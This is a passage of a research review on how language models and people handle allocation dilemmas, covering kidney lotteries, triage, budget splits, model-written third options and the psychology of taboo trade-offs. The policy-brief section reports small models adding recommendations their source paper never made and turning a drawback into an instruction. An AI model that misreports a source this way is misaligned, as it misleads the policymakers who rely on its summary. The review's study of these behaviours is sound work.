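Earlier work disagrees about what happens to models' leanings without a forced choice. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, summarises two of the results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that once they corrected for the order and labels of the answers, models' survey choices moved towards random. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural leanings grew stronger when models no longer had to pick from a closed list. In CDEval, researchers read six free-text answers from GPT-4 and judged five of them balanced, with no stated preference. Six answers are too few to establish a rate,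 and they concerned cultural attitudes, not scarce resources.

Choi and colleagues found that giving people and models four real options instead of two changed which values their chosen options expressed.

### Who gets the kidney, and who flips a coin

Organ allocation is closer to the officer's problem, because one of the patients must go without an organ. Two studies with some of the same researchers gave models a way to avoid picking a patient, and their results seem to contradict each other.

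In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, nine models chose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When flipping a coin was also an option, people chose it regularly and models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models, but still much less than people. The models also rarely chose the other wordings the researchers tried, including "Both patients deserve the kidney" and "I need more information".

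Even without the coin, the models' answers were more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs of patients, 17.31% of people's answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.24% to 6.19% for the individual models.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In its scenario, two patients need the same kidney, and whoever doesn't get it will probably die within a year. The patients are alike except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. Patient B has since stopped, is unlikely to relapse and has the same life expectancy as Patient A. The model could choose Patient A, choose Patient B or "decide randomly".

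People chose Patient A in 67.6% of answers, while the models decided randomly in 82.6% of trials. Models and people held patients like Patient B almost equally responsible for their own behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. But the models rated it much more unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 out of 7 compared with people's 3.9.

Hosseini and colleagues tested five of the models to see whether the wording of the third answer mattered. The models chose "decide randomly" 79.3% of the time, "leave it to chance" 77.8%, "flip a coin" 73.5% and "decline to choose" 59.1%. Most of the preference for the third answer therefore remained when it was reworded, but the models were more willing to leave the decision to chance than to give no answer.

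Whether the questions shared a conversation mattered about as much. In the main test, each model worked through a series of scenarios and questions in one conversation, as the human participants had. When the researchers put each question in a separate conversation, random allocation fell from 83% to 64%. An official who asks a single question may therefore get a named patient more often than the main result suggests.

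Hosseini and colleagues argue that their result is compatible with the earlier one in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, where the patients differed in ways that many people consider relevant, such as age, and the models acted on those differences. In the newer study, the patients differed only in past behaviour, which the models didn't use. The models' written explanations support this reading. The researchers examined explanations from five models, covering 279 trials in which the model had rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose a lottery. In 97% of these trials, the explanation acknowledged the responsibility and then appealed to fairness. But a program sorted the explanations by keyword, which is a crude method, and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer.

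Another possibility is that models have changed. Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies. Within the newer study, the most capable models in the explanation test chose the lottery in 98% of trials and the lighter ones in 72%. GPT-5.5 chose it in every trial and GPT-5.4-mini in 41%. Separating the two explanations would require giving the newer models the older scenarios, with the coin flip included.

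The hospital can hold a lottery without extra money or organs, so this third option isn't an invented one. One patient gets the whole kidney, so it isn't a compromise either. Because the two patients have the same prospects, choosing at random saves as many years of life on average as choosing Patient A. Recommending a lottery makes clear that one patient will go without, although chance will determine which one. This is a much better answer than a plan to "expand access to transplantation."

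The lottery would be harder to defend in the county's case. Dialysis keeps patients alive and the day centre mostly doesn't, so a coin toss would ignore a difference the board probably cares about. The two kidney studies suggest that models choose between groups that differ in a similar way, at least when given a fixed list of answers.

### Ventilators and emergency rooms

Models that are allowed to argue at length may still have to choose from a fixed list of options. In *Simulating Ethics* (2025), panels of models with different assigned personas debated how three English hospital trusts should share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. At least 26 patients would have to wait or go without, whatever the panel recommended. The models argued in ordinary prose, but then voted on allocation rules written by the researchers. The researchers published the full transcripts, so readers could check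 how often speakers mentioned those 26 patients or proposed borrowing ventilators from another region.

Researchers can also find out whom a model's advice puts at risk without asking it to weigh the groups against each other. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency triage, where an adviser can err by keeping a patient with an emergency at home or by sending someone to hospital unnecessarily. The researchers ask a model how likely a patient is to have an emergency and, in a separate query, what the patient should do. From many such pairs of answers, they work out how much more weight the model's advice gives to avoiding the first mistake than the second.

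Suppose missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary hospital visit, and let p be the probability of an emergency. Sending the patient to hospital makes sense if pr is greater than 1 − p, which means that p must be greater than 1/(1 + r). If r is 4, the adviser should send anyone with more than a 20% chance of an emergency. If a model sends patients only when its own estimate passes 80%, it is behaving as if an unnecessary visit were four times as bad as a missed emergency.

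Such a model could express deep concern for every patient in its written answer, and the ratio would still show that it was putting people with emergencies at risk to save hospital capacity. The method needs many comparable cases and a choice between set recommendations, so it can't be applied to the officer's single question. But it shows that a forced choice can reveal a tradeoff that the accompanying text leaves out.

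### A budget that has to add up to 100%

Dividing a fixed budget is less restrictive than choosing between two options, because a model can give something to everyone, but more money for one area still means less for another. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas containing 72 categories. The prompt gave the total budget ($390 billion for Spain) and described problems such as youth unemployment, expensive housing and an ageing population. The percentages had to add up to 100. Each model did this six times per country, which produced 48 budgets.

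The models gave pensions and older people an average of 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. The researchers' reference figure, based on actual European spending, is 40% to 45%. GPT-4o gave them about 8% in both countries, and Claude gave them the most, 25.6% in Spain and 19.7% in Germany. Housing received about 8.7% in Spain, against a reference figure of about 2%, and employment received about twice its reference share.

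Part of the gap comes from the task's design. The reference shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing add up to about 94% at the middle of their ranges. The models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and several other areas, which left less for pensions. It is fairer to compare only pensions, health, housing, employment and families. In Spain, the models gave pensions roughly a quarter of the money that went to those five areas, while the reference gives pensions about half. The shortfall is therefore smaller than it first appears, but still large.

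The researchers suggest that models follow public debate, in which housing and youth unemployment get more attention than pensions that governments have owed for decades. That is plausible, though the study didn't test it. The prompt's mention of the housing crisis and youth unemployment may have drawn money towards them, but it mentioned ageing too, and pensions still did badly.

The models' budgets aren't necessarily worse than the real ones, and some people would like Spain to spend more on housing and less on pensions. But a government that adopted the models' allocation would have to cut payments that older people rely on, and it would need to tell them so. Because the total is fixed, anyone who compares the models' numbers with current spending can see this cut. If the officials had asked an open question about Spain's priorities, a model could have recommended "major investment in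 housing and youth employment" without mentioning pensions.

The format didn't encourage the models to mention the cut either. They had to justify each category's allocation in one or two sentences, and the prompt didn't include current spending. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán analysed these sentences by counting words. GPT-4o often wrote that a sum "ensures" some result, while Claude and DeepSeek used words such as "support", "care" and "programs". The counts can't show whether any sentence acknowledged that pensioners would lose money, but models asked to justify spending are unlikely to have written many that did.

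The study also gives limited evidence about compromise. GPT-4o spread the money fairly evenly, while Claude and DeepSeek concentrated it in a few areas. An even spread can be a way to avoid setting priorities, like running both county services at half capacity. But people tend to put something on every line of a 72-line form, so the same model might spread its money less if it had only two lines.

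GPT-4o and DeepSeek divided both countries' budgets in almost the same way, even though the prompts described different problems. Results could also vary widely between runs, with DeepSeek giving health anywhere from 7% to 24% of the Spanish budget. An official who ran the model once would see precise percentages and have no reason to suspect that the next run might give quite different ones.

### Do the findings conflict?

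The results of *Crocodile Tears* and the business study are compatible, although models seem to decide firmly in the first and ChatGPT seems to try to get the benefits of both options in the second. When the researchers offered two options, models in both studies mostly favoured one, and the same one each time. But ChatGPT sometimes gave an answer that the business researchers hadn't offered. Models in *Crocodile Tears* had to place themselves on a scale, where the equivalent answer would have been a mark in the middle.

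The format may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different models and different subjects. The subject seems to matter. In *Crocodile Tears*, which used the same format throughout, models took the midpoint five times as often in routine trade-offs as in tragic ones. If open answers follow that pattern, "do both" will be more common in business advice than in advice about dialysis, and the business study will overstate the officer's problem. But the lottery results suggest that models can also avoid naming a loser in tragic choices, at least when the two patients are nearly identical.

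The clearest evidence that format affects results comes from tests that changed only the format. In tests by Hosseini and colleagues, rewording the third answer and separating the questions each moved the results by around 20 percentage points. Both changes kept a fixed list of answers. Letting models write their own answers is a bigger change and could have a bigger effect.

None of these studies gives a model an allocation dilemma, lets it answer freely, and counts how often it invents an option or leaves out the people who lose. A direct comparison would ask the same model the county's question as a choice between two closures, as a choice that includes half capacity, and with no list of options. It would also need current models, because developers have replaced all four models in *Crocodile Tears* and the kidney results give some reason to think that newer models answer differently.

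The officer can ask a model which service to close if the partnerships fall through, then ask again in a separate conversation with the two services in the opposite order. If the model picks the first-listed service both times, she shouldn't take either answer to the board.

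## How good the third options written by models are

If the finance officer asked a model for a third option, it would write one that might be good. Choi and colleagues used MoralAltDataset, their collection of 307 dilemmas, to test how good such options are. People and 15 models chose among the options in each dilemma, and then people rated third options written by humans and by three of the models.

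About half of the dilemmas are problems a person might bring to an adviser, which GPT-5 wrote from summaries of film plots. The other half are problems an AI system might face in its own work, such as in healthcare, and GPT-5 filled out the two original options.

In a made-up example of the format, Elena manages a village reservoir during a drought. The remaining water can save the orchards, which employ most of the village, or supply downstream households until it rains, but not both.

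- Option A: Send the water to the orchards.
- Option B: Send the water to the households.
- Option C, the compromise: Give households enough for drinking and cooking, and send the orchards anything above a marked level.
- Option D, the reframed alternative: Ask the bottling plant upstream to release water from its private reserve until it rains.

Option C divides the water Elena already has, so some trees die and the households go without washing. Option D could spare everyone, but the plant's manager hasn't agreed to it and the reserve may be too small. Reframed alternatives are especially likely to have this problem, because many rely on someone outside the original dilemma.

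Graduate students and people with graduate degrees wrote the third options for 164 of the dilemmas, and the researchers supervised them to make sure they didn't use AI. The target was at least 15 dilemmas in a session of about two hours, or roughly eight minutes to read each dilemma and write both alternatives. GPT-5 wrote the third options for the other 143, and the researchers filtered them.

### Who chose the third options

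Twenty-five people aged 19 to 34 took part in the choice task. Five of them answered each dilemma, and the most common answer counted as the human choice. Each model answered five differently worded prompts with the options shuffled, and its majority answer counted as its choice. The table shows how often the choice was a third option of either kind.

| Who wrote the third options | People chose one | Models chose one |
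|---|---|---|
| People (164 dilemmas) | 60.4% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) | 62.2% | 82.0% |

Across all 307 dilemmas, this is about 61% for people and 60% for models, so the results don't show that models compromise more than people. The rate is higher for models in the second row but higher for people in the first. The figures also include reframed alternatives, such as telling Elena to ask the bottling plant, which isn't a compromise.

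It is harder to explain why the author mattered so much more to models than to people. Models may favor GPT-5's writing style. GPT-5 wrote or reworded options A and B in both groups, so models compared its prose with the students' in the first group, while all four options came from GPT-5 in the second. If style explains the whole difference, 82.0% is the better estimate of how strongly models favor third options, and they favor them more than people do.

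But the two groups also contain different dilemmas. The students could skip any dilemma that seemed impossible to them, and the first group has a larger share of dilemmas about AI systems. The researchers' filtering may also have left GPT-5 with unusually strong alternatives. The comparison therefore describes only these two sets of dilemmas. GPT-5 also wrote alternatives for the 164 dilemmas in the first group, so researchers could easily run a fairer test by swapping those in for the students' alternatives and asking the models again.

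The wording of the prompt also affected how often models chose third options. The standard prompt told models to consider whether each option was ethical, feasible and helpful in resolving the conflict. When Choi and colleagues gave 12 models a neutral prompt instead, all 12 chose third options less often. When the prompt stressed resolving the conflict, 11 of the 12 chose them more often than under the standard prompt. An official who asks "How can we resolve this?" may therefore hear about more third options than one who asks "Which service should close?"

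Models were also not very good at picking out the dilemmas in which people took a side. When people chose a third option, models did too about two-thirds of the time. When people chose one of the original options, models still chose a third option about half the time. A model that picked a third option at random 60% of the time would nearly match the first figure, which Choi and colleagues take as a sign that people and models agree about when a dilemma calls for an alternative.

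In the adviser dilemmas about safety and security, however, people and models both rarely chose either kind of third option. The researchers suggest that people and models prefer a decisive judgment when someone's safety is directly at stake. This fits the *Crocodile Tears* result, in which models seldom took the midpoint in tragic trade-offs. This safety exception is a reason not to apply the 60% figure to the county's decision, since patients who miss dialysis can die.

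### What readers thought of them

Choi and colleagues recruited 61 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to judge the quality of the writing. The participants compared pairs of alternatives from four sources: the students, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5. The table shows each source's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. The average in each column should be about 50%.

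| Writer | Compromise, overall | Compromise, feasibility | Reframed, overall | Reframed, feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29.3% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 67.7% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 57.2% | 59.5% | 53.5% | about 54% |

(The last figure is worked out from the other three in its column.)

Readers preferred all three models to the students overall. GPT-5 did best, especially with reframed alternatives, where it led the students by 44 points in reader preference but by less than one point on feasibility. An alternative's appeal is therefore a poor guide to whether it would work.

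GPT-5 was weak on feasibility, but Claude and Qwen both comfortably beat the students on feasibility and on overall preference. GPT-5 did best on the qualities that define each type of alternative. For example, it won 68.8% of comparisons on how well the alternative reframed the conflict, while the students won 21.0%. An adviser who tries hard to be original may pay less attention to whether anyone could carry out the idea.

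These results seem inconsistent with those of the choice task, in which people picked third options about equally often whether students or GPT-5 had written them. Different people did the two tasks and saw different sets of dilemmas, which may explain the discrepancy. Someone could also admire how neatly a third option balances two aims and still think that Elena should send the water to the households.

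### The expert scores

Two evaluators also scored the alternatives from 0 to 100 against checklists. Two of the checklist questions come close to the test for an invented third option. One is whether the action stays within the scenario's limits on resources, law, time and social conditions, and the other is whether the people it depends on could realistically be expected to cooperate.

| Writer | Compromise, within limits | Compromise, cooperation | Reframed, within limits | Reframed, cooperation |
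|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.0 | 75.5 | 76.0 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.3 | 78.3 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5 | 81.3 | 86.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 81.8 | 79.8 | 77.5 | 68.3 |

Every model scored higher than the students on all four measures, though some of the gaps are small. This is evidence against the idea that models' third options are usually unrealistic. At least when someone asks for a realistic alternative, models seem to write options as practical as those of educated people working quickly. All four writers also scored lower on cooperation for reframed alternatives than for compromises, as the bottling plant example suggests.

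The models led the students by much more on structure. GPT-5 scored 88.5 for how well its compromises handled the trade-off, while the students scored 57.8. It scored 90.0 for how far its reframed alternatives changed the dilemma, and the students scored 60.0. GPT-5 also did best on ethics, which three philosophy specialists scored separately. It averaged 89.2 across 14 questions drawn from three moral theories, and the students averaged 74.5.

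GPT-5's lowest ethics score, 75.6, was on whether the alternative would bring more benefit than the other options, including the original two. The county board would care about this more than most of the other questions, because a third option can be fair, honest and respectful and still do less good than closing one of the services.

The researchers chose the two evaluators who scored feasibility and structure from the people who had done the writing task well, not for any knowledge of hospitals or water supply. The evaluators judged statements of about 25 words, attached to stories a few lines long. The instructions for writing the adviser dilemmas told GPT-5 to leave out the consequences of the two original options. A reader can tell whether a bottling plant might plausibly help a village, but can't check whether the plant's reserve holds enough water. Nobody carried out any of the alternatives,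 so all the feasibility scores are predictions.

The checklists also have no question about whether the alternative identifies who will be worse off. One question about compromises is whether both sides get substantial weight, with a suggested split of around 50:50 or 60:40. Running both county services at half capacity would do well on that question, but it could be the worst of the three plans if dialysis patients can't safely miss half their sessions.

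### What the prompts asked for

The prompts required a third option and ruled out some of the worst answers. An alternative had to be realistic and specific enough to act on. A compromise needed an explicit rule, such as a threshold or an order of priority, and could not use vague language about "balancing both". The students' training included similar warnings.

A reply about "innovative partnerships" would have broken these instructions, so the good scores show what models can do when someone asks carefully. The officer could ask in the same way, perhaps telling the model to spend no more than the $600,000 and to state a rule for dividing it. It might then suggest keeping the minibus for patients with no other transport and spending the rest on day-centre places for people who live alone. She could work out what that plan would cost. She would still have to ask what happens to people with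 dementia who live with an exhausted spouse, because nothing in the instructions requires the model to mention them.

Unlike the students, the models also had no option to skip. They couldn't answer that no alternative would spare everyone, even when that was true, and such an answer could earn no credit in a study that collects only alternatives.

The reframed alternatives differed between models. Choi and colleagues sorted them by the values they expressed, one of which was cooperation, meaning collaboration and mutually beneficial outcomes. In the adviser dilemmas, cooperation made up 21.3% of the values in Llama 3.3's alternatives and 16.7% in Mistral Large's, compared with 7.3% in the students' and 6.0% in GPT-5's. Cooperation can be a good idea, and the category also covers things like mediation, but these differences suggest that the officer's chance of hearing about partnerships may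 depend on which model she uses.

### When a summary adds new policies

Some evidence about uninvited options comes from a different task, writing policy briefs, which are short summaries of scientific papers for policymakers. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this by comparing their briefs with ones that researchers had published about their own papers. These briefs are supposed to report a paper's conclusions without adding recommendations.

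One paper is about technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. If governments pay for removal through an unregulated carbon market, the companies' owners could make enormous profits, which would increase inequality. According to the brief on this paper, capping profits could help, but at the risk of stimulating too much or too little carbon removal. Its advice to policymakers is to be aware of this trade-off.

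Qwen3-8B, a small model, produced a brief that recommended considering public or cooperative ownership and replacing carbon taxes with progressive income taxes, among other measures. Wu and colleagues say that none of these policies are stated in the paper. Their criticism also covers profit caps and cross-border subsidies, which seems too harsh because the authors' brief also discusses profit caps and transfers to poorer countries. The ownership and tax proposals are more clearly the model's additions.

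The two briefs also treat profit caps differently. In the paper's version, a cap may reduce inequality but may also lead to the wrong amount of carbon removal. In Qwen's version, such measures "must avoid distorting markets or discouraging investment". This turns a drawback of the policy into an instruction to avoid it. A minister reading this could believe that a well-designed cap has no downside. Qwen's brief stated drawbacks more openly elsewhere, for example in warning that international transfers might still benefit rich people in the countries that receive them.

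A second example concerns fossil fuel subsidies. The authors' brief reports that more than 90% of attempts to remove them fail. It advises governments to concentrate on the most damaging fuels, especially coal, which means leaving some other subsidies alone for now. It also recommends measures that last longer, such as investing in public transport. The brief by Gemma 3 12B, another small model, recommends such measures "alongside, rather than in place of, subsidy reductions", and suggests building public support through clear communication and compensation. Wu and colleagues criticise this brief for not saying who should do what, or when. It also never suggests putting coal first, as the authors' brief does.

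Nobody had asked either model for new options, so these examples are closer to the officer's situation than MoralAltDataset is. But the researchers picked them to illustrate failures, and two examples are too few to estimate how common the problem is. Larger models generally wrote better briefs. On the policy implications section, another model scored Grok 3 at 89.4 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B at 79.9. That score combines accuracy, coverage, conciseness and fit with the paper's message, so it can't be used to work out how often a trade-off disappeared.

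### Asking for help early or late

The quality of third options may also depend on when a person brings in the model. *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports a randomised trial with 305 MBA students working on strategic decisions. Some had a model's help from the start, while they were still defining the problem. Others had it only when they began generating and evaluating ideas.

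Help from a model led the students to consider more alternatives. But when they had that help in the first stage, while defining the problem, their alternatives also became less strategically focused. This didn't happen when students defined the problem themselves and used the model only afterwards. The researchers suggest that students remembered the model's early description of the problem and that it kept influencing what they looked for. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested separately.

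A less focused list isn't always worse, because it may include a good idea that a narrower search would have missed. The trial was also about business strategy, not decisions that could affect someone's dialysis. Still, a model that helps define a problem can change which solutions seem relevant. If the officer begins by asking how the county could "rethink support for vulnerable residents", partnerships will seem like a natural answer. This gives her another reason to settle each group's minimum before she asks.

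## Why audiences punish those who name a trade-off

If the finance officer gets a frank recommendation to close the day centre, she still has to present it on Thursday, perhaps in front of the families of the 140 people who go there. They may be angry about the closure, and angrier that she weighed their relatives' care against money. Psychologists have found that observers can think badly of someone just for considering certain trade-offs, even when that person makes the right choice. An official who expects that reaction has a reason to prefer advice in which nobody loses.

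### Outrage and cleansing

In *Taboo Trade-offs*, Fiske and Tetlock (1997) argue that some comparisons offend people because they seem to damage a relationship: "to compare is to destroy". A parent who works out how much money would make up for losing a child seems not to understand what being a parent means, even if she would never take the money. They expect the strongest reactions when someone applies market prices to things that people believe a community should share.

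Cultures differ on which exchanges are offensive. In much of rural Burkina Faso, according to Fiske and Tetlock, neighbours will happily help someone thresh grain in return for food or beer, but would take an offer of wages as an insult. The same people work for wages when they migrate.

Tetlock and colleagues tested reactions to such deals on 127 students from American campus political groups. The students judged five ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and nine taboo ones, including votes, body parts for transplant and the right to adopt an orphan. The researchers measured moral outrage by combining harsh judgments of the character of anyone who would allow the deal, feelings such as anger, and a wish to punish or avoid that person. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the ordinary ones.

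The taboo deals hardly bothered the libertarians. There were only 12 of them, but the difference was large, which suggests that an official's reception depends partly on the audience.

The study also tested for what the researchers call moral cleansing, which means reaffirming a value after thinking about violating it. Students rated how willing they would be to help fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Liberals and conservatives who had just read about the taboo deals averaged 5.68 and 5.46 out of 7. Those who answered before reading about the deals averaged 4.35 and 4.48. These ratings measure stated intentions, since no one had to volunteer.

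### The administrator who took his time

In the second experiment, 228 participants judged Robert, the hospital director who had to decide whether to save Johnny, a five-year-old. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story. Robert chose either between Johnny and another dying boy (the tragic version) or between Johnny and other uses for $1,000,000 (the taboo version). He found the decision either easy and made it quickly, or very difficult and made it only after long thought. He then either saved Johnny or didn't.

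In the taboo version, outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert spent the money on the hospital's other needs and 2.45 when he saved Johnny, so he could avoid most of it by saving Johnny. His choice hardly affected outrage in the tragic version, where it averaged 3.72 when he saved Johnny and 3.81 when he saved the other boy.

Taking his time helped Robert in the tragic version. The table shows average outrage at Robert and participants' willingness to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign, which was the measure of moral cleansing.

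| | Quick and easy decision | Slow and difficult decision |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, taboo version | 3.23 | 4.48 |
| Outrage, tragic version | 4.37 | 3.18 |
| Volunteering, taboo version | 4.46 | 5.33 |
| Volunteering, tragic version | 4.27 | 3.87 |

Participants thought less of Robert for deliberating a long time when he was choosing between a child and money, but more of him when he was choosing between two children. They rated him best when he quickly chose Johnny over the money (1.51) and worst when he thought for a long time and chose the money (5.71). Even when he saved Johnny, they judged him more harshly if he had hesitated. This fits Hanselmann and Tanner's finding that people consider taboo trade-offs easy, since someone who struggles with an easy choice may seem not to hold the value at all.

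The experiment can't separate the effects of time and difficulty, because the quick decision was always easy and the slow one always hard. Tetlock and colleagues also acknowledge two possible explanations for the volunteering results. Participants may have felt tainted by the story and wanted to make up for it, or they may have concluded that the world needs more organ donors.

Telling the board how long she thought about the closure should therefore help the finance officer if she has described it as a choice between two groups of sick people, but could hurt her if she has described it as a way to save money.

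The story told participants what Robert was thinking, so he never had to announce his reasoning. A real director can keep such thoughts private, and these results give him a reason to. Robert also had no third option, so the study doesn't show how participants would have judged a director who promised to save both boys, or how they would have felt about him after one of them died.

### When people learn who pays

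Naming the people who bear a cost can change decisions as well as reactions to them. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked 330 participants to imagine selling fire insurance in Columbus, Ohio, to a homeowner in a high-risk area. To make a fair profit, the company could charge $1,000 in that area and much less elsewhere, or $430 everywhere. After setting a price, some participants learned that 70% of residents in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the low-risk area, and could then change the price.

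Although the fire risk had not changed, 27 of the 52 liberals lowered their price, compared with 9 of the 40 moderates and 2 of the 48 conservatives. Liberals cut the price by an average of $190, and everyone else by an average of $22.

Many of the liberals evidently cared who would be worse off, but they could act on that only once they knew. This is a good reason to be open about who loses, but it also shows why someone who wants a particular decision might not mention the affected group. People are especially alert to racial unfairness because of its history, so mentioning dialysis patients or people with dementia might have a smaller effect.

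### Making a trade-off bearable

Outrage at a taboo trade-off can depend on how the trade-off is described. In a 2003 paper, Tetlock reported that people often accept such a trade-off once someone redescribes it as routine or tragic, and he called moral boundaries "alternately punitively rigid and forgivingly flexible".

Speakers can make a trade-off sound routine by talking about "costs and benefits" and "analysis" instead of money and sacred values. The psychologist Adam Waytz, in Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*, thinks this vague language hides what makes the exchange upsetting. Speakers can also make a trade-off sound tragic by stressing that it is necessary. For example, people are more willing to sell their organs for transplants when they hear that this is the only way to save lives.

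On Thursday, the officer could say, "A cost-benefit analysis supports consolidating adult services," which would probably upset nobody but give the board almost no information. Or she could say that the closure lets 90 people keep their transport to dialysis, which is a fact the board needs.

An adviser can make an honest account of the costs easier to hear, but the same technique can make a bad decision seem acceptable. The tragic description is usually the more honest of the two because it mentions another group with a claim. It can still mislead, so someone should check factual statements such as "the only way to save lives". If shared taxis could take the patients to dialysis for $200,000, it would be false to say that only closing the day centre can save their transport.

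A fair test of a description is whether the audience would still accept the decision after hearing what the description left out. The board might well accept the closure knowing that 140 people will lose their places, as long as it also knows about the 90 patients. If it approved a "consolidation" and then learned about the 140 people from a newspaper, it would have good reason to feel deceived.

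Offering money to the people who lose may not help. Waytz describes research by Jeremy Ginges and colleagues with Israelis and Palestinians who refused any compromise on issues such as disputed land. When a proposed deal included a payment, they expressed more outrage and more support for violence. Their opposition fell when the other side offered to give up something sacred of its own. These disputes are very different from a county budget, but the findings suggest that families could be insulted by a cheque for the loss of the day centre, and might respond better to a few hours of care at home.

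The same payment can also take on a different meaning when it is presented differently. Fiske and Tetlock imagine a committee that rejects a market in organs but allows financial rewards for donors, presented as honours for community spirit. They advise such committees to begin by treating people's anger and confusion about taboo trade-offs as sensible reactions rather than errors to correct. An adviser can do this in one sentence without being less accurate.

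There is some evidence that the initial framing also matters. *The Cost of Conviction* describes studies in which framing an issue around sacred values, instead of outcomes, made people less willing to compromise and more prone to outrage. An answer that opens by calling every resident's care "non-negotiable" may therefore make it harder to name a trade-off afterwards.

### Facing a conflict, or putting it off

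In its original 1986 form, Tetlock's value pluralism model predicts that people will reason openly about a trade-off between two values when they hold both strongly and about equally. If one value matters much less to them, they can play it down and hardly notice a conflict.

A revised version from 1996 takes account of the audience. As Fiske and Tetlock explain it, decision-makers who must make a taboo trade-off expect outrage, so they hide the trade-off or describe it vaguely. If that fails, they delay the decision or pass it to someone else. Rivals who don't have to decide can attack them for it. Fiske and Tetlock conclude that reasoning openly about the trade-off is likely to be the least effective strategy for a politician who wants to avoid blame.

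In a 1994 experiment by Tetlock and Boettger, participants played Food and Drug Administration officials who had to decide whether to allow an anticlotting drug called Carozile. The experiment varied how many people the drug's side effects would kill (0, 100 or 300) and how many it would save (300, 600 or 900). Nobody could tell in advance who would live or die. Some participants decided anonymously, while others were publicly accountable for their answers.

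The accountable participants became much more interested in delaying the decision when the drug was currently banned and would kill some people while saving more. Many wanted to wait a year, the longest delay allowed, even though the researchers had told them there was almost no chance of finding a drug without side effects in that time. They also eagerly referred the decision to a fictitious Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis when they could.

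The year's delay closely resembles an invented third option. During that year, the people whom Carozile could have saved would have gone without it. But the researchers offered the delay as an option, so people in the experiment chose an escape rather than inventing one.

Participants who thought about the problem in more complex ways were especially uncomfortable with both approving and rejecting the drug. Someone can see both sides of a conflict clearly and still be unwilling to settle it, and seeing both sides may even make avoiding the decision more tempting.

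Fiske and Tetlock also point out that people tend to feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. A politician who takes from one group to benefit another can therefore expect to make more enemies than friends. In the county's case the imbalance may be worse, because the winning group only keeps a service it already has and may not feel grateful. Running both services at half capacity wouldn't necessarily be safer for the board, since it could leave all 230 users with a complaint.

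### Compromises that aren't evasions

Even if people dislike facing trade-offs, they may not be dodging one every time they compromise. The best evidence for this comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked people how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. In one scenario, fighting only with conventional weapons would kill 6 million soldiers. Bombing 4 million civilians would make the enemy surrender at once and save all the soldiers. The country could also bomb fewer civilians and save fewer soldiers.

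The possible outcomes lie on the line s = 6 − 1.5c, where c is the number of civilians spared (at most 4) and s is the number of soldiers saved, both in millions. Sparing 2 million civilians means saving 3 million soldiers. Anyone would prefer to spare 3 million civilians and save 3 million soldiers, but sparing 3 million civilians leaves only 1.5 million soldiers saved. An invented third option is like a point above this line, because it is better than every real option but nobody can choose it.

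Participants chose from a short list, with numbers rounded to the nearest million:

- 6 million soldiers and no civilians die.
- 5 million soldiers and 1 million civilians die.
- 3 million soldiers and 2 million civilians die.
- 2 million soldiers and 3 million civilians die.
- No soldiers and 4 million civilians die.

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online. Each participant worked through 21 scenarios with different numbers, then did so again with one detail changed, such as whether the soldiers had volunteered. Six of the 21 scenarios offered only the two extremes, so each participant had 30 opportunities to choose an intermediate option, and 71% did so at least once. One such choice wouldn't mean much, but 85% of the people who compromised within a set of scenarios did so at least three times, and these people chose intermediate options 58% of the time when they were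 available.

The researchers then checked whether these choices were consistent. Someone whose choices show that she prefers outcome A to outcome B, and later B to A, has contradicted herself. The test also detects longer chains of conflicting choices. A participant could produce up to 152 contradictions across the 21 scenarios, and simulated participants who answered at random typically produced 61. In the main version, in which neither the soldiers nor the civilians had wanted the war, 59% of the people who compromised produced none, and 92% produced seven or fewer.

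Someone who mechanically split every scenario down the middle would also do well on this test, apart from small rounding errors. But on average participants didn't do that, and seemed to be weighing two things they cared about. They saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. They also gave more weight to civilians' lives when the soldiers had volunteered, and roughly equal weight to both groups when the civilians had supported the war.

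Guzmán and colleagues presented the results as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory of moral judgment. In Greene's account, people have an emotional response that rules out harming innocent people and allows no compromise, while slower reasoning adds up the lives. Greene replied that the theory allows for compromise judgments. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered in *Reply to Greene* (2023) that it can't explain why those judgments are so consistent. Both sides accept that people make compromise judgments, but they disagree about how the mind produces them.

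The participants also had little reason to fear blame, because they were answering an online survey and nobody would hold them responsible for the war. Each option stated how many soldiers and civilians would die, so people who compromised could see who would be harmed. They wanted a compromise without needing anyone to hide the deaths or invent an option that avoided them.

A compromise can still be a poor choice. In the scenario above, 5 million people die under the middle option and 4 million under the last one, so compromising means a million more deaths. Some participants may have thought this was justified to spare civilians.

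### Would people judge an AI adviser this way?

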